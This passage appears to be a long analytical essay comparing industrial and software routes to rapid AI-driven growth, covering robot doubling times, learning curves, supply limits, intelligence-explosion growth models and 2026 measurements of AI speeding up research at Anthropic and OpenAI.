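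The management factor relies on the same doubtful comparison between average and excellent firms. But the two-year starting estimate ignores compounding, which would shorten it. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, capital that produces 48 per cent of its own value each year doubles in about 17 months, before allowing for wear. A modest improvement in management would then bring the doubling time close to a year.

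The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. An economy that doubles every year has to recover it ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the doubling time to one or two years to allow for this and for the expense of building in a hurry. They then shorten it to about one year because free mental labour would make robots cheaper.

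Binder's estimate of roughly a year is better evidence because it follows materials through the whole supply chain. It also shows why the price of a robot matters so little. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The steelworks, power stations and factories behind it take much longer to reproduce, so they limit how fast the economy can grow. Even if robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in just over two years with equipment running the same hours as today.

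These figures are for an economy that reinvests nearly everything it makes. People now consume about four-fifths of output. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months. Products in high demand, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled about every two years with human workers. Davidson and Hadshar favour a doubling time of about a year in their main text, but conclude in their appendix that it would be "a few years". One to two years seems the best-supported range for the early phase.

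Factories designed for robots could reproduce faster than factories designed for people. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder removes the offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems that exist only because firms employ humans. He also lets industries return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. Equipment could be flimsier too. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold in thirty years, so building a machine to last that long would be almost entirely wasted effort. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, using only methods that have already been used at scale. The savings from removing offices are fairly certain, but those from flimsier machines depend on engineering that nobody has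 worked out in detail.

### Learning curves

With fixed technology, robots multiply at a constant rate. But manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If a robot comes to take half as much work to build, the same robots can build twice as many in the same time, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar could not find trustworthy figures for how many times robot production must double to halve costs, so they collected figures from other industries. Hardware industries need 1 to 2.5 doublings, energy needs 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole needs about 3. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but they are a well-known exception. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will need 1 to 5 doublings.

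Suppose there are a million robots, their number doubles every year, and learning halves the doubling time after every three doublings. After three years there are 8 million robots, and their number now doubles every six months. A year and a half later there are 64 million, doubling every three months. They reach 512 million after 5.25 years and pass a billion about six weeks later. Without learning, this thousandfold increase would have taken ten years.

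| Doublings of the stock needed to halve the doubling time | Years to grow a thousandfold, starting at one year per doubling | Starting at two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| No learning | 10 | 20 |

Nesov uses the ten-year figure in his timetable for an industry-first takeoff. His thousandfold buildout would come nearly five years sooner if learning proceeded at the rate of the whole economy.

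The table probably exaggerates the effect of learning, because a cheaper factory still takes time to build. Binder illustrates this with a simple model in which new capital starts work only after a delay:

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

Here *g* is the growth rate, *a* is the growth rate without any delay, and τ is the delay in years. With a delay of six months, capital that would otherwise double every year doubles every 16 months. If capital became eight times as productive, it would double every six weeks without the delay, but about every four months with it, so growth would be less than four times as fast as before. To keep growth accelerating, builders have to shorten construction as well as cut costs.

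Learning curves also become unreliable when extrapolated far beyond the data. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever made. Extended to that many robots, their middle curve brings the doubling time down to a few hours, and their steepest curve to less than a second. Nobody could build a robot in less than a second, so the curve must flatten at some point, but it is unclear how soon.

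### How many robots do factories make now?

For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the production of five types of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
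| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly household vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Many uses, with a recent surge in military demand |

Production of humanoids is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most of them cannot yet do much useful work. If the trend held until 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider this trend anomalous and trust the one for quadrupeds more. Chinese companies have cut the price of quadrupeds to less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Industrial arms already do more factory work than any other type of robot, but their production is growing slowest.

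These trends show how production grows when most robots have limited uses. To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Soviet tank production grew 1.3-fold a year before and 1.9-fold during. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. With a similar increase, production of quadruped robots would double every five to eight months, and production of more established types every 10 to 16 months. Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and robot companies have no such power, but a machine that replaced manual workers might attract far more money than any of these weapons did.

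Building new factories would take much of the first year. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière expect urgent projects in China to take six to nine months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can take less than one. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, about 40,000 people to build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These are small numbers for a large country, so relying on people for final assembly wouldn't prevent a first surge in robot production.

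The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but humanoids also need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. If robot makers bought them all, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times present output. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, would limit output to the same number. Torque sensors and encoders that measure joint position would limit it to about 1.25 million a year, and servo motors to about 4.5 million.

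More dexterous hands would lower these ceilings. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But a reducer is much easier to make than an advanced chip, because its tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and it needs no cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

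If the surge began at the end of 2027, they judge that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Nesov's timetable is faster, with robot makers matching the car industry's sales, about 83 million a year, three to five years after robots become useful. Reaching that level from 5 to 10 million would take another three or four doublings. If production doubled every year, that would be six or seven years from the start of the surge. A later surge would start from a larger industry and might go faster.

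Binder models the same transition for the whole economy and also finds a slow start. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, the prices of physical goods rise because investors bid against everyone else for machinery and builders. More people may also work in factories than before. The start of an industrial explosion could therefore look much like an ordinary boom for several years.

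### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

The power sector is the slowest part of a solar-powered economy to reproduce. In Binder's tables, solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce what it needs to replace itself, whereas steelmaking takes less than three weeks. Binder therefore asks in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as was used to build it, if engineers cared only about speed.

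His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll over the ground and staple down. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and lasts one year, compared with about 25 for an ordinary panel. A year is long enough in an economy where each panel only has to last until its successors are working. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Aluminium cables carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres. The whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

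The smelters, factories and vehicles that make the system also take energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger these machines are on average, and the less output they have had over which to spread that cost. With *g* as the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates give:

g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

The solution is about 0.054, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent processing materials and building factories lengthens this to 16 days. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain.

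This is a limit on how fast the power supply could grow if everything else kept up. The calculation leaves out the manufacture of robots, chips and other complex machinery. Binder accepts that these may be harder to speed up, and his tables suggest that they would be. If energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate of an economy with present production methods would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The economy's doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half.

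The design also includes technology that nobody has proved at this scale. Researchers have shown that one battery catalyst lasts hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder assumes decades of engineering advances. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories behind it. Errors in individual parts may cancel out, but every machine left out makes the system look faster than it is.

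*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a desert colony of specialised machines, called "auxons", that would turn sunlight, air and dirt into more machines and solar panels. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* reports that the colony would double every six months and could grow from a football field to cover the continent in ten years. But ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would bring it to about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 16 years, which is still very fast.

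### Mines, permits and chips

If the number of robots doubles every year, the copper and steel needed to build them doubles too. But mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so its costs can rise a lot without slowing the economy much. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne as the best deposits run out. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.79. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the reserves. An economy that switched to electricity would take closer to two years than one to double.

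The long delay in opening new mines doesn't by itself determine how fast the economy can grow, because miners can start building before the capacity is needed. Critics argue that the delay is too long, since finding and studying a deposit usually takes more than a decade, and planning and construction take over four years more. But if a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, miners have to start work on eight times as much new capacity as they would need today. That is expensive but possible if they know where the ore is and believe the growth will continue.

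The objection is much stronger for growth measured in weeks. Binder's solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts. At a doubling time of 16 days, it would grow from 18 terawatts to that size in about 40 days. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs might avoid caesium, but either solution would require building new plants within those weeks.

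Permits could slow an early industrial explosion more than mineral supply could. Binder's faster estimates assume that AGI eliminates all regulatory delay. By his formula, a two-year delay on all new capital would lengthen the doubling time from one year to two. He argues that regulation can't stop the process everywhere, because permissive states and countries would collect the profits. This is plausible for factories that can move, but less so for mines, which have to be where the ore is, or for power lines that cross several jurisdictions.

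Each robot also needs computing power. Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, puts the human brain at 10^15 operations a second, roughly half the capacity of an H100. If a robot needs as much, the world's present stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents could run some 40 million robots around the clock if it did nothing else. Making 83 million robots a year would require new chips equal to about twice the present stock every year. But plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude, so chips might be a trivial expense or the main limit.

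In the discussion of *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one commenter thought advanced chips were the most likely bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital in the economy he describes, and that a larger industry could compensate for long lead times, though he hadn't studied the question in detail. His answer works for an economy already organised for rapid growth, but it is weaker for the first few years, when production starts from today's fabs and a limited supply of EUV machines. Robots could use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in quantity, if their software became efficient enough.

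### Fruit flies and superintelligent engineers

The third stage, nanotechnology, is based on the observation that small things reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double within hours but are too simple to follow complicated instructions, so Davidson and Hadshar look instead at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. From these figures, they suggest days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots could eventually double.

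The comparison shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but flies have an easier task than factories. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas factories have to extract metal from rock and make steel, glass and computer chips. Some algae double in a couple of hours on sunlight alone, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Advanced nanotechnology that did those things would need cables and batteries, and he expects it to double in weeks. Only a system that used all its energy on the spot might double in several days.

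In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho call the fly comparison weak evidence. Their larger complaint is that almost nobody has estimated how difficult particular technologies are, though people have thought hard about how capable AI might become. They recommend choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimating how long the job would take. Binder's solar design is the only public example they could think of.

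Denain and Ho also give examples of early engineering estimates that succeeded, though they admit that they picked successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and a rocket got there 41 years later. But his calculation didn't establish when that would happen. Someone who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar criticism of Binder's work, that it shows an industrial explosion could happen but shows very little about how likely it is.

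Other critics think the estimates are too slow. One commenter asked why evolution should limit a superintelligent engineer, given that cheetahs don't limit how fast cars can go. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, because engineers might outdo biology or might fail to match it when building something as complicated as an economy. Another commenter expected superintelligence to go straight to nanotechnology without building robots first. That could well be true, but only if the intelligence explosion has already happened.

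### How capable does the AI have to be?

An estimate can support an industry-first order only if the AI it assumes could exist before an intelligence explosion.

| Estimate | Speed | AI it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, humanoid production | 5 to 10 million a year, three years after a surge begins | Robots that can do most manual work, with people in charge |
| Binder, present methods | Doubling in about a year | AI that can do all the work people do, with no new technology |
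| Davidson and Hadshar, first robot factories | Doubling in about a year | Abundant AI that controls robots as well as the best human workers |
| Binder, redesigned production | Doubling in four to eight months | AI that can also redesign most industries around robots |
| Binder, solar power only | Doubling in ten days to a month | AI and robots with decades of engineering advances behind them |
| Davidson and Hadshar, nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | AI that has invented machines nobody can yet design |

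All of these require AI well beyond today's, which cannot yet run a robot through most manual jobs. But the estimates of about a year don't require superintelligence, and AGI that learns slowly would be enough if it could master physical work. Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from growth theory, that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Davidson and Hadshar's figure depends partly on superhuman management, and without it would be closer to two years than one.

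The solar design is much harder to fit into a scenario where the industrial explosion comes first. AI that could complete decades of engineering in a year or two could probably speed up AI research too, and Davidson and Hadshar expect research to be automated first. Slow-learning AGI might reach the same technology after many years of industrial growth, but then the fast doublings would come near the end. Learning curves have a milder version of this problem, because some of the improvement they measure comes from research, and slow-learning AGI might improve production more slowly than human engineers have.

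If the industrial explosion comes first, the relevant figures are therefore a starting doubling time of one to two years, which halves after every three to five doublings. At those rates, a thousandfold expansion takes about 5 to 15 years, and long construction times would push it towards the upper end.

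## Why might software move first instead?

Even without an explosion, software is on course to become a thousand times more efficient before robots and factories could multiply a thousandfold. The compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every 4.5 months, according to an estimate used in Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). At that rate, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in less than four years. That isn't a thousandfold gain in usefulness, but software clearly starts out faster.

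### Software's head start

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to be easier to automate than physical work because it covers a narrower range of tasks and happens entirely on computers. It also leaves records, since researchers write documents and meeting notes and a company can record their screens, whereas data on how people handle objects is expensive to collect. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, add that AI research has many clear measures of success and that AI companies know their own work extremely well.

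Algorithms and robots also improve at different speeds. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar estimated that algorithms doubled in efficiency at least once a year, and robots once every one to four years. The range for robots is wide because Goldman Sachs had forecast that their cost would fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year, then estimated that it had recently fallen by 40 per cent.

Software also has an advantage because developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ thousands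 of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, but even at the low end, one training run would yield the equivalent of two million researchers, and robot makers would need years to build two million robots.

These are good reasons to expect AI to speed up software progress before it speeds up construction. They don't show that the software loop would sustain itself, because millions of AI researchers could still run out of good ideas or chips to test them on.

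### When does software progress feed itself?

Growth models turn this into a condition that researchers can compare with past data. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research input, which combines compute C with labour L. Leaving out constants:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

E = C^p × L^(1−p)

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to research input, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and p is compute's share of research input.

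Suppose that in the past software (A) grew at a steady rate r while research input (E) grew at a steady rate q. Because A's growth rate was constant, E^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β, so λq = βr, or λ/β = r/q. The ratio r/q is therefore the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles once.

Now let AI do all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ(1−p) − β). It rises over time if:

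(r/q) × (1 − p) > 1

Above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and below 1 it takes more.

In early 2025, Greenblatt gave figures for language models in the discussion of a post he wrote with Mallen. Each year, software improved 3- to 4-fold, compute grew about 4-fold and labour roughly doubled. He counted the doubling of labour as a 1.6-fold increase because two researchers achieve less than one working twice as fast. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which makes p about 0.4.

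With software growing 3.5-fold a year, r = ln 3.5 = 1.25 and q = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84. Multiplying r/q, which is 1.5, by 0.6 gives 0.9, just short of the threshold. With 4-fold growth, the result would be 0.99.

This calculation counts better software only as a way to run more copies of the same AI. But a gain in training efficiency also lets developers train a more capable model with the same chips, and each copy of that model is worth more than one copy of the old one. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson cited small machine-learning experiments in which one doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. He settled on an estimate of 2. If labour grows as A² instead of A, the left side of the condition doubles from 0.9 to 1.8.

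Some of the inputs have newer estimates. A 4.5-month doubling time means software improves about 6.3-fold a year. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Greenblatt's more recent model puts compute's share at 0.45. Labour is harder to update because AI now supplies some of it. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If researchers gained as much, labour would have grown about 2.5-fold over that year instead of 1.6-fold. The table leaves the growth of compute at 4-fold because the leading companies have probably expanded their compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025.

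| Inputs | Software growth per year | Labour growth per year | p | Result | If capability gains double it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Early 2025, faster software | 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Newer software growth and compute share | 6.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.45 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| Same, counting AI's labour | 6.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

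The newer figures leave it unclear whether software passes the threshold, because faster software growth raises the result and faster labour growth lowers it again. The answer depends mostly on how much a more capable researcher is worth, which is also the input with the least data.

Davidson's own estimate in early 2025 started instead from image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. He raised this to 2.8 to include gains in capability, and to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. He then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger systems, and to 1.2 because ideas would probably run out faster over time. His range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale,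 which implies about a 58 per cent chance of a value above 1.

### How fast would the acceleration be?

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research labour in three areas of AI, drawn from work by Ho and Whitfill. These figures already refer to labour alone, so they should be compared with the threshold of 1 without multiplying by 1 − p. All three central estimates are above the threshold, but two of the three 90 per cent ranges extend well below it, one down to 0.38.

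Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although larger teams usually duplicate some of one another's work. If the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and 44 months with λ at 0.5. Equally strong evidence for an explosion can therefore imply quite different speeds.

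The calculation also leaves out the jump in research speed when AIs first take over the work of researchers. With Greenblatt's early-2025 figures, a workforce a thousand times as large would immediately make research about 18 times as fast (1,000 raised to the power 0.7 × 0.6). Even if the loop then slowed down, years of progress could arrive within months. This estimate extrapolates the model far beyond the data, and Chan and colleagues warn that such models may not hold for very large amounts of research labour.

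Each trip around the loop also takes a minimum amount of time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time one AI system needs to produce an improved successor. The usual equations predict that, above the threshold, capability will reach infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, but Ord finds that even approaching such a date requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

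Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into six months. But if no generation can be shorter than a week, the pace levels off at 52 generations a year. Progress could still accelerate after that, but only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

Growth with a fixed generation time can still be very fast. If each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve AI 2-fold, 3-fold, 4-fold and so on, eight generations multiply capability by 362,880 in two years. Ord's result rules out one mathematical form of explosion but doesn't make a dangerous explosion much less likely. He also notes that equations like those above describe an explosion of efficiency or labour more than of intelligence. Since AI could also work on becoming smarter, he regards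 them as something of a lower bound.

Training runs can take three months or more and are probably the hardest part of the cycle to shorten. In Nesov's slow-learning AGI scenario, they stay long. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its initial training, or use more efficient training to reach the same level sooner. They don't know how far either method could go.

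### Do experiments need ever more chips?

The takeoff condition assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, with p fixed at 0.4 or 0.45 no matter how large the workforce gets. This assumption can't hold indefinitely. If researchers could think ten billion times as fast, they would spend almost all their time waiting for experiments, and only more chips would speed up their work.

The formula behind Charles Jones's illustration of economic bottlenecks can express this too. Let σ measure how easily labour replaces compute in research. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour speeds up research only by a limited factor:

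maximum speed-up = (1 / p)^(σ / (1 − σ))

When p is 0.4, the limit is about 1.3-fold if σ is 0.2, 2.5-fold if σ is 0.5 and 39-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit. A software-driven takeoff could therefore pass the threshold at first and stall later, as compute became scarcer relative to labour.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mixed. They cite Whitfill and Wu, whose limited data suggest that a software-driven takeoff is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle then, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so each experiment still takes the same share of a company's chips. If small experiments are enough, the obstacle largely disappears.

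The historical record is consistent with fixed compute being either a minor or a serious limit on software progress. Compute for research has grown about 4-fold a year, but so has the size of the largest models, which means companies can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Software has still improved rapidly. Researchers may learn most of what they need from small models, in which case fixed compute is less of a handicap than it seems. Or a few large experiments may be indispensable, in which case a million extra researchers would have to share them.

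Developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. They could also choose their experiments more carefully. Chan and colleagues note that AI sometimes predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Training on the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, more than any human researcher could study, could improve those predictions. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. The best human researchers may learn ten times as much from each one as very good researchers do, with brains of nearly the same size and design, so there is little sign that people have reached a limit on how much an experiment can teach.

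But AI systems that do research run on the same chips they need for experiments. If a company used a fifth of its compute to run them and the rest for experiments, each would have only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. More efficient software lets the company run more of them but leaves each with less compute for experiments. This matters little when an experiment adjusts an existing model, since that would need less compute too, but it matters more when an experiment trains a new model from scratch, because those models would have to be smaller and smaller compared with the leading ones.

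The companies treat compute as scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the chips allocated to certain training experiments on the Astra model by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used chips equal to about 85 per cent of the cut for work on other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, although this doesn't show how much those experiments contributed to progress.

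### What if new algorithms depend on larger computers?

Past software gains may also have depended on growing hardware. Some algorithms help only when computers are large. Chan and colleagues, citing work by Gundlach and others, give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. An analyst who measures efficiency as computers grow would count its whole benefit as software progress, although most of that benefit required the extra hardware. If the number of chips were fixed, such discoveries would eventually run out.

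Image recognition gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of ability, where larger computers help less. Davidson's reduction from 3 to 1.7 is based on this difference.

If half of the recent progress in language models, measured in doublings, depended on scale, software growth with fixed chips would fall from 6.3-fold to about 2.5-fold a year. The takeoff result would fall from 1.15 to 0.57. Counting gains in capability would raise the result back to 1.15. These are the two largest uncertainties in the calculation, and they have opposite effects of about the same size.

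Estimates of software progress mostly cover the initial training on large amounts of text. They tend to leave out gains from later training and better tools, so the true return to research may be higher. But Chan and colleagues expect that growth in compute has inflated these estimates. If the inflation is large, an intelligence explosion would need a continuing buildout of compute, and software could not easily get far ahead of industry.

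### What AI companies measured in 2026

Until recently this debate had little direct evidence, because AI did little AI research. But Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent.

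Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each human working day. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the company's public prices. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

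Activity is a poor measure of progress, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. A large gain in one speeds up the whole by much less. METR (July 2026) considered this problem at Anthropic, where contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. The overall gain depends on how much of their effort had gone into coding. If it was a third, they would have become about twice as productive, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

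Software progress rises less than researchers' productivity because experiments still need compute. With labour's share at 0.55, researchers who are twice as productive improve software only about 1.5 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, or about 40-fold, which Greenblatt considers far too high.

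METR then measured progress more directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

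That figure warrants caution. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR was judging well-specified tasks, which AI tends to master first. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's own view was fairly close to METR's. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,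 2026).

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, when AI was doing little research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of most of the earlier one. But the earlier case shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed in late 2025.

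Tadepalli offers another explanation, which is that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and research compute both rise to twice their previous trend, software progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the gain. If AI caused 80 per cent of the total on METR's accounting, labour's part would be about 44 per cent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. With chips fixed, the same gain in labour would have made progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The speed-up at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence for a software-driven takeoff than it first appears, although it is still evidence that AI is improving AI.

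### From a doubled pace to an explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew much stronger conclusions from METR's work. If AI causes 80 per cent of a doubling in speed, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7-fold (2 raised to the power 0.8). In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast was a less than 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

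| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

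Most of these methods depend on data from the same company over a short period, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The full model also gives later dates when Lifland and colleagues also assume that the speed-up in May was only 1.2-fold. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But seeing no bottleneck at twice the old pace is weak evidence that none would appear at twenty times the old pace.

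Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that these forecasts tend to combine. He thinks the evidence strongly suggests that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but supports only more moderately the idea that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

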